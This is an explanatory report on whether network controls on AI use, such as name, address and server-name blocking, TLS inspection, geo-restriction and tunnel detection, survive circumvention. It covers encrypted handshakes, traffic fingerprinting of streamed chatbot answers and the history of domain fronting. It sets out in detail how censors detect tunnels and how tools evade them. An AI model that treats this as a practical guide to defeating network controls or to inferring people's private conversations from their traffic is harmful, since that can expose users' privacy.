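# Can network-layer controls on AI use survive determined circumvention?

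## What can a network see and block when someone uses an AI model?

Most people use AI models that run in a data centre rather than on their own machine. Their questions and the model's answers travel over networks that other people operate, such as an office or school network, an internet provider's lines, or in some countries a state-controlled gateway at the border. The operator of any of these networks can monitor the traffic or block it. Governments do this to keep their citizens from using foreign chatbots, and employers do it to keep company documents from leaking into chatbots. AI companies do something similar at their end when they turn away users in certain countries. In this report, a network-layer control is any monitoring or blocking of AI use that works on the traffic between the user and the model.

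This report uses "network-layer" loosely, to cover controls at the application, transport and network layers of the internet's design. To an engineer, the network layer is only the level at which packets of data carry numerical addresses. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023), a reference document of the Internet Research Task Force, describes filtering at all three layers.

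### One request, step by step

When an employee opens a chatbot's website on an office laptop, the laptop looks up the site's numerical address (its IP address) through a server called a DNS resolver, then connects to that address. The browser's first message in setting up the secure connection usually includes the site's name in plain text, in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI). The server needs this name because it often hosts many sites and must present the right certificate. The laptop and server then agree on keys, and TLS, the protocol that secures the connection, encrypts the rest, including the prompt, any uploaded file and the answer. The answer arrives in a stream of small packets while the model is still writing it.

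All of this passes through the internet provider and the employer's gateway, the machine that connects the office network to the internet. The table compares what each can read on ordinary settings with what reaches the AI company.

| Step | Internet provider | Employer's gateway | AI company | Control that acts here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Site name, unless the lookup is encrypted | The same, and which laptop asked | Usually nothing | Name blocking |
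| Connection to an address | Destination address and time | The same, and which laptop | Address the connection comes from | Address blocking; geo-restriction |
| Opening message | Server name, unless hidden | The same | Server name | Server-name filtering |
| Prompt | Size and timing | Size and timing; full text with TLS inspection | Full text and account | TLS inspection; the company's own account rules |
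| Streamed answer | Size and timing | Size and timing; full text with TLS inspection | Full text | TLS inspection |

An employer's network controls don't apply when an employee uses a personal phone on mobile data. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that gateway logs show a connection to an AI provider but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if both call the same provider. A model running on the employee's laptop produces no outside traffic to log.

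### Blocking by name and by address

The easiest place to block a chatbot is the name lookup. An employer can run the resolver that office machines use and have it return no answer for the chatbot's name. A state has to block lookups sent to resolvers it does not own. In China, according to Batke and Edelson's *Censorship*, equipment near the border receives a copy of each lookup, compares the name with a list of banned ones and, on a match, sends back a forged reply with a wrong address. The forged reply nearly always arrives before the true one because it has less distance to travel. Researchers found in 2024 that this system was blocking close to 1.1 million names. It had earlier blocked tens of thousands of harmless sites whose names resembled banned ones. For example, the ban on torproject.com also blocked mentorproject.com. Batke and Edelson rate name blocking as easy to get round,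 even for people with little technical knowledge, and the Chinese authorities back it up with other methods.

In address blocking, routers discard every packet bound for a listed address, whatever name the user looked up or protocol the browser uses. Hall and colleagues call this extremely effective because the user can only get past it by sending the traffic through another machine. They also call it crude. A router's table can hold a few thousand such entries at most, and many websites use content delivery networks, companies such as Cloudflare that serve thousands of unrelated customers from the same pool of addresses, so blocking one customer's address also blocks others who share it.

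Identifying a connection to an AI company therefore depends a good deal on whether the company has addresses to itself. Anthropic has its own published address ranges for its API, the interface through which programs call its models, so Canale and Soulis could identify a connection to them without a domain name. Connections to providers behind a shared content network were much harder to identify. Even though their detector runs on the laptop, where it can check the machine's record of recent domain lookups, it could identify these connections only until that record expired, after one to five minutes.

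Both methods also need a list of services, and the AI market changes faster than most lists are updated. Microsoft's tool for finding cloud applications in traffic logs has a catalogue of more than 31,000, and by design it finds only those. Some services resell hundreds of models from many companies through one interface, so a network operator sees only the reseller's name, whichever model is used.

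### Filtering by server name

When several sites share an address, filtering equipment can tell them apart by the server name in a connection's opening message. It cuts connections whose server name matches a list and leaves other sites on the same server alone. Hall and colleagues list eight governments that do this widely, including those of South Korea, Turkey, Iran and China. It takes more processing than address blocking, because the equipment has to look inside packets and keep up with the traffic.

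In China, a match usually leads to a reset. The equipment sends each computer a forged message that appears to come from the other, telling it to close the connection. It then disrupts any new connection between them for around 90 seconds. Batke and Edelson say this is just long enough for many users to decide that the site is unreliable and stop trying. Much of the effect therefore falls on people who never learn that they were blocked.

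The field's obvious weakness is that the browser fills it in. Domain fronting exploited this by naming a permitted site in the field while asking the shared server for a blocked one, until the companies with the most popular domains changed their systems to stop it.

### Reading the prompt

Nothing described so far reveals what the employee typed. To read it, the employer needs TLS inspection, which decrypts the traffic at the gateway and encrypts it again. Normally this is impossible, because the site proves its identity with a certificate signed by a recognised authority, and the gateway has no such certificate. An employer gets around this by installing its own root certificate on each laptop, so that the laptop accepts the certificates the gateway presents. The laptop's encrypted connection then ends at the gateway, which decrypts the prompt, applies the employer's rules and opens a second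 encrypted connection to the real site.

This method is far more precise than the others. An employer can block the upload of a source file but allow an ordinary question, or allow the company's account on a chatbot but block a personal one. Coarser filters can't make these distinctions because the traffic goes to the same domain name and IP address in both cases. But the method works only on managed devices, whose software and settings the organisation controls. A visitor's phone will not trust the gateway's certificate and will show a warning or fail to connect. Some applications accept only their maker's own certificate, so the employer has to exempt them or do without them. The gateway also decrypts staff members' traffic to their banks and doctors unless the employer makes further exceptions.

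Internet providers have no comparable access to their customers' machines. A government can try to get around this by forcing certificate authorities to issue false certificates, a method Hall and colleagues mention. But providers usually work with encrypted packets.

Packet sizes and timing can reveal some of the content of an encrypted AI conversation. A chatbot streams its answer a few words at a time, so the length of each packet follows the length of the text inside it, as *NetEcho* (2025) explains in detail. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes classifiers that use only packet sizes and the gaps between packets to identify conversations on a chosen sensitive topic. In earlier work that Canale and Soulis cite, Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) used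 176 statistics from each recorded exchange, none of which depended on the content, to distinguish between models and between categories of prompt.

These findings are serious for privacy but somewhat less useful for blocking. An observer needs a capture point on the path and a classifier trained for each provider, and gets only a probability that doesn't identify the person or program sending the traffic. Simpler signals are usually enough. Ericsson (2025) measured AI traffic in one mobile network and attributed 60% of it to ChatGPT and 25% to the design application Canva, a breakdown that requires being able to tell the services apart.

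### What newer encryption hides

Three changes to the internet's protocols have been removing the signals that blocks rely on. The first is encrypted name lookup, which sends the query to the resolver over a secure connection, so an internet provider can no longer see the name or insert a false reply.

QUIC, standardised in 2021, is a newer way of carrying web traffic and accounts for about 30% of what Cloudflare handles. It encrypts every packet, including the first, which contains the server name. However, any observer can work out the first packet's key, because it is derived from a value sent unencrypted. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* that China's censors were decrypting these packets on a large scale and had been blocking QUIC connections by site name since 7 April 2024. Decryption takes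 so much computing power that the filter becomes less effective under moderate traffic. An employer can avoid that work by blocking QUIC altogether, so that browsers fall back to the older method.

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) goes furthest in hiding which site a user visits. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), the standard published that March, has the browser send two opening messages, one inside the other. The outer message names only the hosting company. The inner message contains the real server name and is encrypted with a key that the host has published, normally in the DNS. A host that supports ECH decrypts the inner message and connects the user to the right site. Someone monitoring the connection can see that the user visited a site hosted by Cloudflare, for example, but not which one.

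According to the ECH standard, a network can still identify a site from an unencrypted name lookup, which happens before the connection starts, or from an IP address that only one service uses. An AI company with its own address range would therefore gain little from ECH.

Deployment is also lopsided. In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains and found ECH on 8.2% of them by February 2025. Cloudflare accounted for 99.99% of those. Their method reads keys from the DNS, so it would have missed the large deployment at Meta that *Towards a Complete View of Encrypted Client Hello Deployments* reports, because Meta's keys do not appear in the DNS. In mid-2025, about one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day. Hajda and colleagues also loaded some 150,000 sites that advertised ECH and monitored every request.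 The first connection hid the site's name 97% of the time, but on 8.9% of the sites at least one request to the same domain, often to a subdomain such as "www" or "api", lacked ECH and exposed the name. That 8.9% will probably change as support for ECH spreads, but *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?* (Ristić, 2026) reports that OpenSSL, the software that handles encryption on most web servers, has only just added support, which will take years to spread.

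Some censors already block the use of ECH. Dropping every opening message that contains an ECH field would cut off most browsers, because Chrome and Firefox put a dummy field in all their connections. Niere, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) in Censorship Circumvention*, tested from inside three countries and found censors using two other methods. Since November 2024, Russia has blocked ECH connections to Cloudflare, which it identifies by the standard name that Cloudflare uses in the outer message. China and Iran block encrypted lookups, which prevents browsers from fetching the key they need to use ECH.

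ECH does fairly little to limit an employer that controls the user's laptop. It mainly limits internet providers, which have only the connection to work with. Rescorla and colleagues note that an organisation can disable ECH by policy on the machines it manages, or intercept the connections outright. Ristić describes a similar approach, in which the organisation controls DNS lookups, removes the ECH keys from the replies, and inspects TLS with a root certificate.

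### Refusal at the far end

Despite all this encryption, the AI company can read the prompt, which it has to decrypt in order to answer. The company's own control is geo-restriction, a refusal to serve users in certain countries. It looks up the connection's address in a database that assigns address ranges to countries, and it can also check the account, the phone number or the means of payment. But the address it looks up is that of the last machine to forward the traffic. If the user connects through a tunnel (an encrypted connection to an intermediate server, as with a VPN) or through a relay that forwards many customers' requests under its own accounts, that address belongs to the intermediary.

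A company may cut off users because a government demands it. Hall and colleagues count a demand that a service cut ties with a category of users as a method of censorship, and they give an example from Spain during the conflict over Catalan independence. They say the usual worry about such demands is that the category is too broad.

### Who imposes controls, and for what

States, organisations and AI companies use overlapping techniques for different ends. The most familiar is data protection. Samsung, for example, banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Others want to prevent people from using a model, such as a school that blocks chatbots so that pupils write their own essays, or a government that objects to what a foreign model will say, though governments also worry about data going abroad. AI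 companies with geo-restrictions may be following the law, or may want to deny a rival the use of their best models. Some organisations mainly want to know who uses which tools. The detector that Canale and Soulis built shows users a notice to acknowledge and records the acknowledgement, without blocking anything.

What each party can see and block depends on what it controls. A state can command every internet provider in its territory but has little control over people's devices. Hall and colleagues consider compulsory filtering software on personal devices hard to scale and easy to defeat, except where someone installs it before handing the device over, as happens with children, students and employees. An employer's advantage rests entirely on that exception, so it covers only the devices the employer manages. The AI company has complete control over its own model but knows its users only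 by their accounts and IP addresses.

### What counts as surviving

People who disagree about whether network controls work are often measuring different things. In a made-up example, a firm blocks a chatbot that 600 of its staff would otherwise use. Of these, 400 give up when they run into the block and 200 try to get round it, 150 of them successfully. The block has cut the number of users by 75%, from 600 to 150, but it has also failed to stop 75% of the people who tried to get round it. Both figures are accurate, so the firm's head of security could cite the first to defend the block while a critic cites the second to argue that it doesn't work.

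Remaining use is the share of would-be users who try to get around the block, multiplied by the share of those who succeed, which here is 200/600 × 150/200, or 25%. Most of the reduction can come from people who never try, as it does here with 400 of the 600. If word spreads and 400 people try with the same rate of success, 300 get through and use falls by only half, although the block is technically just as strong.

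Which number matters depends on the aim. A government that wants a foreign chatbot to stay marginal may be satisfied with a 75% fall in use. Batke and Edelson make a similar point about China's filtering in general, which lets some traffic through but stops enough, often enough, to serve its purpose. An employer protecting source code is in a worse position, because any one of the 150 can do the damage alone. The fall in total use hardly matters to a company trying to deny its model to a rival, because the rival is by definition a determined user, one who will spend time or money, or take some risk, to get through.

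Counting users can mislead as well. If the 150 were the firm's heaviest users and had sent half of its prompts, the block has removed half the prompts, not three quarters. The 400 who gave up may have moved to a chatbot the firm had not blocked, in which case use of the blocked tool has fallen sharply but overall use of AI has hardly changed.

A control can also be judged by how often people who get round it are noticed. If the firm spots 140 of the 150 people who get round its block, the block is weak but detection is excellent, which may be enough for an organisation that mainly wanted to know who uses what. This is hard to measure, because the people who succeed in getting round a control are the least likely to appear in the records. If all 150 reach the chatbot through tunnels, the firm's log will show a 100% fall in direct connections to it.

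The last criterion is collateral damage, the legitimate traffic that a block also stops. This affects people who never wanted the blocked service. Ristić reports that large parts of Cloudflare's network stop working in Spain whenever a football match is on.

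## Can a network recognise AI use inside an encrypted tunnel?

A tunnel defeats name and address blocking because it hides the chatbot's name and address from the network operator. The user's device encrypts each request and sends it to an intermediate server outside the operator's control. That server looks up the chatbot's name, connects to the chatbot and sends the answer back through the tunnel. Batke and Edelson, in *Blocking Circumvention Technologies*, give the example of someone in China who opens the *New York Times* through a tunnel. The filtering equipment detects only an innocuous address unrelated to the newspaper. The server name that the browser sends to the site also travels inside the tunnel, so server-name filtering fails too.

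To recognise AI use in a tunnel, an operator has to notice that a connection is a tunnel and then work out what it carries. Many operators can stop once they have found the tunnel. A state that bans tunnels can block the connection whatever it carries, and an employer that forbids them already has a breach of its rules. The contents matter more where tunnels have accepted uses. For example, China keeps a list of approved tunnelling technologies so that foreign businesses can send secure email and visit blocked sites, and many companies give their staff a VPN for remote work.

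### Server lists and probes

The simplest response is to block the addresses of known tunnel servers. Tor, a free network that passes each connection through at least three volunteer-run servers, used to publish a list of those servers, and in 2009 China blocked the addresses on it. Tor began sending out new addresses by email, but within a year the censors had collected those too. According to Batke and Edelson, by 2016 the censors were reading Tor's source code as soon as it appeared and blocking the servers named in it before anyone in China could use them.

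The intermediate servers of Snowflake, a tool that connects people to Tor, are harder to list because most are volunteers' web browsers, which come and go. A central broker matches each user with a volunteer. In *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*, Chen, Bocovich and colleagues tested how much a censor could learn by posing as an ordinary user. Over 48 days in May and June 2025, their two test clients repeatedly asked the broker for matches and collected more than 21,000 addresses. Snowflake had around 160,000 volunteers on an average day that June, and turnover among them made the collected addresses less useful. In simulations, a censor with more clients did much better, while faster turnover made its blocks less effective.

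Whole networks were a better target for blocking than single addresses. Blocking the top 1% of the networks that Chen and colleagues observed would stop more than 30% of the volunteers they found. It would also cut off about 2.5% of the million most popular websites, though none of the top 100. This collateral damage is fairly low, but the figures cover only websites. Many of these networks serve homes, so the block could also stop direct connections to them, such as video calls.

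China has used a two-step process since at least 2011 to detect tunnel servers that are on no list. Its equipment first looks for a fingerprint, a pattern in the visible part of a connection that is typical of a certain tool, such as the format of the opening messages or the length of the packets. It then probes the suspected server by trying to connect as a user of that tool would, sometimes by resending the packet that raised the suspicion. If the server responds as a tunnel would, the system may block its address, usually for 12 hours to several weeks.

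Probing a server often doesn't lead to blocking, however. Batke and Edelson describe an experiment reported in 2020 in which researchers ran 63 tunnel servers. Many of them received a flurry of probes, but China blocked only three. The researchers could not tell why, but suggested that a person might make the final decision, or that some of the software they were testing was better at resisting probes.

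The fingerprint can be rough because a probe then checks the matches. In August 2021, researchers ran a two-step system of this kind for a week inside a mid-size internet provider to look for OpenVPN, a protocol used by many commercial VPN services. The system found 86% of their own test connections that used plain OpenVPN and 73% of those in which the VPN company had disguised the protocol. It wrongly flagged at most 393 of the roughly 10 million other connections long enough to examine, or 0.0039%. The disguises often failed because the company also ran a plain OpenVPN server at the same address or a neighbouring one, where a probe could find it. This was true of 34 of the 41 disguised services.

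Developers of circumvention tools responded to probing by building servers that reply only to visitors who prove they are genuine users. The censor then has only the traffic itself to analyse.

### Traffic that looks too random

Some tunnels encrypt every byte from the first packet. They lack the readable headers that start an ordinary secure web connection, so a filter has no format to match. But hardly anything else on the internet looks so random, which makes these tunnels easier to detect. On 6 November 2021, China started blocking such connections in real time, mostly without probing the servers first. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues worked out the rules by sending specially made packets from machines in China to machines in San Francisco and recording which ones led to a block.

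The filter examined only the first packet of data. In well-encrypted data, about half of all bits are ones, an average of four per eight-bit byte. The filter let a packet through if it averaged at most 3.4 ones per byte, or at least 4.6. It also let through packets that contained enough readable text or began like ordinary web traffic. It treated the rest as tunnels and cut the user off from that port on the server for three minutes.

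To find out how much legitimate traffic such rules would stop, Wu and colleagues applied them to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder, without blocking anything. The rules matched 0.6% of the connections. Many of the matching connections began with the same few bytes, which truly random data would not do, so they probably came from obscure but harmless programs.

China avoided most of this damage by using the filter sparingly. Of the 5.5 million foreign addresses that Wu and colleagues could classify, 98% were unaffected. The affected networks were popular hosting companies, which rent servers to anyone and so are a likely place to find tunnels. Even on those networks, the filter acted on only about 26% of matching connections, apparently at random. People using a tunnel were still likely to trigger a block, because they make many connections. At a 26.3% risk each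 time, the chance of making ten connections without triggering a block is about 5% (0.737¹⁰).

Developers whose tools had millions of users started changing the first packet in January 2022 to evade the filter, and their changes reportedly still worked in February 2023. China stopped using the filter on 15 March 2023, according to a timeline by Wu and colleagues. The blocking had begun two days before a major Communist Party meeting, and it stopped two days after the end of the parliamentary session that re-elected Xi Jinping as president. The authorities may tolerate more mistaken blocks at politically sensitive times, though Batke and Edelson say the reasons for ending it are unknown. A different form of blocking, aimed at tunnels that imitate ordinary secure web traffic, had started in October 2022.

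The filter also ignored UDP, the protocol QUIC runs on. China's separate filter for QUIC, which Zohaib and colleagues studied, looks for the names of banned sites. If a tunnel runs over QUIC, the banned name is inside the tunnel, where that filter can't find it.

### The base-rate problem

Whether a false-positive rate of 0.6% is low enough depends on how rare tunnels are. A hypothetical detector on a network with 10 million connections might catch 90% of tunnels and wrongly flag 0.1% of other traffic.

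| Share of connections that are tunnels | Tunnels | Tunnels caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the traffic is legitimate in each case, but there are fewer and fewer real tunnels to find. The share of alarms that are right, known as precision, is

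precision = D / (D + F × N)

where D is the detection rate, F is the false-positive rate and N is the number of ordinary connections for each tunnel. To get back to 90% precision in the bottom row, the detector would have to reduce its false-positive rate to about 0.001%, a hundredth of what it was.

For *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks* (2024), Wails, Sullivan and colleagues recorded about 54 million connections on a university's Wi-Fi network over two weeks in 2022 and added tunnel connections of their own. A detector they rebuilt from earlier research caught 98% of the tunnels and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary connections. When half of the connections were tunnels, as in the original laboratory test, 97% of the connections it flagged were tunnels. That share fell to 3% when there was one tunnel for every thousand ordinary connections.

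The false alarms were also unevenly distributed. The detector wrongly flagged 13% of connections to ports outside the thousand most common. Wails and colleagues point out that an uncommon program may still be critical, so the overall rate can hide some serious mistakes.

Tuning the detector by hand to one tunnelling protocol greatly reduced false alarms, but the detector then caught only 47% of the tunnels, and it caught none after a small change to the protocol. A neural network did better, with almost perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 0.29%. But at one tunnel per thousand ordinary connections, only 26% of its alarms were correct.

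### Handshakes inside the tunnel

A more general method is to look for a second handshake inside the encrypted traffic, which most tunnels produce. A handshake is the exchange of messages that sets up a secure connection, and a browser opening a chatbot through a tunnel still has to complete one with the chatbot's server. The messages are few, come in a fixed order and have fairly predictable sizes. The browser's opening message is usually between 200 and 550 bytes, while the server's reply can run to several thousand. Encryption hides the contents of these messages but not their order, direction or approximate size. An ordinary connection has no reason to contain a second handshake inside its encrypted part, so finding one there suggests a tunnel.

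Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues tested this for 30 days in 2023 at an internet provider with about a million users (*Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes*, 2024). They ran 23 configurations of tunnelling software and compared the results with more than 110 million connections from the provider's network. The detector found over 70% of the connections made by the four most popular protocols in their standard form. It also flagged 0.0544% of ordinary secure web connections, and they conservatively counted all of these as mistakes. They expect the same principle to work, with some adjustment, on tunnels that run over QUIC.

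Random padding, which adds meaningless bytes to change the size of each packet, was only a partial defence. In one configuration it reduced detection from 86% to 69%. Two heavier padding schemes reduced it to between 44% and 51%, even against detectors built specifically for them, and those detectors gave more false alarms. Combining several streams of traffic in one connection, which mixed the handshake packets with others, worked better and reduced detection to between 13% and 37%.

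The base-rate problem affects even the best of these results. At 70% detection and 0.0544% false positives, false alarms would outnumber correct ones once tunnels made up fewer than about one in 1,300 connections. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that at a national firewall their method would probably flag more legitimate connections than tunnels.

They also argue, correctly, that a moderate detection rate is enough, because browsing through a tunnel creates hundreds of connections and the censor has to catch only one to block the server. But the same rule would also block busy ordinary servers. If false alarms are independent, a harmless server that receives 2,000 connections has about a 66% chance of triggering at least one. In the month of the test, the detector flagged connections to 7,100 servers. Streaming, gaming and content delivery services were among those it flagged most, and Xue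 and colleagues concluded that most of the 7,100 were probably not tunnels.

### Judging servers instead of connections

Wails and colleagues found that they could avoid most of these errors by judging each server on many connections. In preliminary tests, their neural network flagged about 96% of connections to a tunnel server, but only about one in 2,000 connections to other servers. The method labels a server a tunnel if the share of its connections that are flagged is above the midpoint between these two rates. After a few dozen connections, the two kinds of server are easy to tell apart.

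The number of connections it needs before deciding is

n = ln(4/α²) / (D − F)²

where α is the acceptable chance of an error and D and F are the detection and false-positive rates for single connections. With an error rate of one in a million, n comes to 32. In a test on 410,911 servers, the method found all 15 of the researchers' own tunnel servers, and after about 30 connections per server the average number of false alarms was below one. The storage it needs is small by a censor's standards.

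This is probably the strongest result in favour of detection, though 15 servers is a small sample and the formula assumes that errors are independent. If an ordinary program resembles a tunnel, the detector may misjudge all its connections, and observing more of them won't correct the error. The method also needs servers to stay at the same address long enough for the detector to build up a record. Wails and colleagues therefore suggest that tunnel operators use many short-lived servers, as Snowflake does. A private server with one or two users may also receive too little traffic on the monitored network for the censor to classify it quickly.

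Tunnel developers can also change the shape of the traffic, meaning the sizes, timing and direction of its packets. *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026) made each tunnel server imitate the traffic of a different real website. This cut detection by the handshake method from over 85% to about 3%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Another classifier found 77% of the shaped traffic when it was trained on examples of every imitated pattern, but only about 8% on patterns it had not seen. Even the 77% rate would be of limited use to a censor on its own, because with one tunnel per thousand ordinary connections and a 1% false-positive rate, only about 7% of the connections flagged would be tunnels.

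Censors are interested in this kind of analysis. Hussain and colleagues report that leaked code from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with ties to the Great Firewall, used packet sizes and directions to identify circumvention tools. The company has sold its products to countries including Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

### Does AI traffic have a recognisable rhythm?

These methods look for tunnels, but they don't reveal whether the person using one is talking to a chatbot or watching a film. The best clue may be the chatbot's streamed answer, which usually goes out one or a few tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. This makes a long run of small packets at fairly regular intervals.

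*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* reports the highest accuracy. The researchers ran ten downloadable models on their own server and gave each one 60 prompts, 100 times over. The typical gap between packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model. A classifier identified which model had produced an answer with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for the individual models), compared with 10% for guessing. With 20 models, it was still right 92% of the time. The most useful signal was the pattern of bursts, or runs of packets in the same direction.

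Every recording in the test came from a language model, so the classifier never had to distinguish a chatbot from video, games or ordinary web pages. It also received each exchange already separated from other traffic. The 97.7% result is therefore almost no help in estimating how often a network would mistake other traffic for AI use, and the base-rate calculation requires that false-positive rate.

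Some of the accuracy also depended on conditions staying the same. When the researchers added instructions around the prompts, accuracy fell from 93% to 70%. In a separate test, they tried to use traffic to identify the type of task a team of AI agents was working on. A classifier trained on teams organised one way was right 83% of the time on similar teams, but only 52% of the time on teams organised differently.

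Agents may be easier to recognise than plain chatbots because they do more than write text. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes images, which sends a short description that is followed by a pause and then a large burst of data. The researchers' system, AgentPrint, identified 50 known agents with an F1 score of 0.866. This score combines precision with the detection rate and has a maximum of 1. When the researchers added agents that the system had not seen before, the median score stayed above 0.80. That test is more realistic, but the unfamiliar traffic still came from agents. They also tested "mixed traffic", but they use the term for the extra material that an agent's web page loads from other companies, so this test doesn't show what happens when a user has several programs running.

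Zhang and colleagues say that traffic from an ordinary text chatbot reveals little beyond how long and how often someone talks to it. This is hard to reconcile with Weiss and colleagues' reconstruction of some of an assistant's responses from encrypted traffic. *NetEcho* went further and recovered about 70% of the information in conversations with medical and legal applications, including the user's questions.

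Recovering text like this is a different task from recognising AI use, and an observer could be good at one and poor at the other. The attacker in *NetEcho* already knows which service the victim is using, and has sent it many similar questions to see what traffic they produce. *Whisper Leak* also starts with conversations with a chatbot, and looks for a chosen topic among them. Someone enforcing a ban on AI has to find the conversation among everything else on the network, but doesn't need to know what the user asked.

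### Tunnelled, mixed and padded traffic

The benchmark did not include tunnelled traffic, so applying its results to tunnels requires some inference. If a tunnel carries only a single chatbot conversation, much of the conversation's timing pattern should survive. The tunnel software encrypts the packets again and makes them slightly larger, but in a simple tunnel they still leave and arrive at about the same times. Website studies have similarly found that packet sizes and timing can reveal which site someone is visiting, even through Tor, although later studies with real traffic found that these laboratory results may not hold up outside the lab.

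Most tunnels carry more than one stream of traffic. A laptop's VPN typically carries everything the laptop sends and receives, so the chatbot's packets are mixed with those from email, file backups and any open web pages. The benchmark's researchers isolated the chatbot exchange before running their classifier, which an observer can't easily do with mixed traffic. The closest measurement comes from Xue and colleagues, who found that combining streams cut the detection of handshakes from over 70% to between 13% and 37%. The loss might be smaller for chatbot answers, because they last much longer than handshakes and give a classifier more data, but Xue and colleagues didn't test this.

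The base rate is more favourable at this stage. Suppose a censor has already found a tunnel and can separate the streams inside it, and one in ten of those streams is a chatbot conversation. If a classifier catches 90% of the chatbot streams and wrongly flags 1% of the others, 91% of its alarms will be correct. At a national gateway looking for rare tunnels, the same error rate would produce too many false alarms to be useful. The censor would still have to show that its classifier achieves the 1% rate on mixed traffic, which none of the AI results above establish.

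AI companies can make this harder by padding their packets, and some do so to protect their customers' privacy. When *NetEcho* appeared in 2025, Cloudflare padded all its traffic, while OpenAI and some others padded only their web chatbots. Their APIs instead sent several tokens in each packet, which obscures the length of individual words but doesn't remove the traffic pattern. *NetEcho* examined seven common arrangements and found that only one had full defences.

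Padding is better at protecting what people say to a chatbot than at hiding that they are using one. It disguises the length of each piece of text, but the packets still arrive at the pace the model writes. In the benchmark, timing features alone identified the model 67% of the time, against 10% for guessing. To hide the timing as well, a company would have to delay some packets and send dummy ones in between, which uses more bandwidth and makes the answers slower.

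## What happens when AI shares servers and software with services too costly to block?

A network operator can usually block a tunnel server with little disruption, because little else runs on it. Blocking is harder to justify when the unwanted traffic goes to the same servers as email, banking or online shopping. Circumvention tools have exploited this for more than a decade through domain fronting, and their history is good evidence of how far collateral damage deters a censor. AI services now share servers and software with ordinary services on a much larger scale, though for commercial reasons rather than to evade blocking.

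### Two names in one connection

A site's name appears in the name lookup, in the connection's opening message, and in a line of the web request called the Host header. The Host header is encrypted, so a network operator can't read it. The server uses it to decide which of its many sites should answer.

In domain fronting, the two visible names belong to a permitted site, while the Host header names a blocked site on the same content delivery network. The delivery network's server decrypts the request, reads the header and fetches the blocked site. The permitted site receives no traffic, and its owner may never know that someone used its name.

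Fifield, Lan and colleagues described the method in *Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting* (2015). A censor can't tell a fronted request from an ordinary visit to the permitted site, so it has to allow both or block both. Fifield and colleagues treat this as an economic choice. Any government that hasn't turned off the internet altogether must benefit from the traffic it allows, so circumvention can succeed by mixing forbidden traffic with traffic the censor values more than blocking the forbidden traffic.

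The value of the shared service varies by country. In a May 2013 survey that Fifield and colleagues cite, the most popular circumvention tool in China ran on Google's servers. About 35% of respondents had used it in the previous month, compared with 29% for paid VPNs. In June 2014, China blocked all of Google's services, which disrupted the tool. The researchers' own prototypes stopped working in China through Google but kept working through other companies' networks.

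Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had all blocked the encrypted messaging app Signal. Signal responded by fronting through Google, so the four countries could block it completely only by also blocking Google's main site. None of them did. According to *A letter from Amazon* (moxie0, 2018), a post on Signal's own blog, the app stayed usable in these countries for a year and a half. Users only had to install it, so it worked even for people with no interest in circumvention.

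### How the cloud companies ended fronting

Fifield and colleagues assumed that fronting would work without help from the company running the shared servers, as long as that company didn't collude with the censor. But a cloud company can end fronting for its own reasons, just by rejecting requests in which the two names don't match.

Google ended domain fronting in April 2018. In a statement quoted in Sophos' *Google and Amazon put an end to censorship dodging domain fronting* (2018), it said that fronting had "never been a supported feature" and had worked only because of a quirk in its software, which a planned update had removed. Signal's blog gives a less flattering account. It says Google was already refusing fronted requests from Iran because of how it interpreted US sanctions, and in early 2018 campaigners pressed it to stop. This seems to have drawn the attention of Google's leaders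 to fronting, and they began to question whether Google should provide cover for sites that whole countries wanted to block. About a month later, Google gave Signal 30 days' notice that fronting would stop.

Some journalists suspected pressure from Russia, which blocked millions of Google and Amazon addresses that April. This is doubtful for Google, because 30 days' notice would mean it decided before the Russian block began.

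Signal then planned to front through Amazon, using the name of Souq.com, an online shop Amazon owned. Signal's code is public, and Amazon learned of the plan from an online discussion of the change. It threatened to suspend Signal's account immediately if Signal used other people's domains without permission. In the same period, AWS's *Enhanced Domain Protections for Amazon CloudFront Requests* announced technical checks on CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network. According to AWS, CloudFront now refuses a request if the account that owns the connection's certificate differs from the account that owns the requested site. moxie0 wrote that the censors in the affected countries only had to wait.

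Other companies took longer. Subramani, Perdisci and Skafidas (2023), in *Measuring CDNs susceptible to Domain Fronting*, tested 30 content delivery networks by requesting a file from one customer's site under the visible name of another. This technique, known as fronting, worked at least some of the time on 22 of the 30 networks, and on 16 of those it worked for every site tested. Cloudflare and CloudFront refused every request. Fastly, another large network, allowed fronting for all the sites tested, and Akamai allowed it for 13 of 25. Akamai's refusals came from different servers than its successes, so the company had apparently fixed only part of its system. Some operators told the researchers that only new customers were protected by default.

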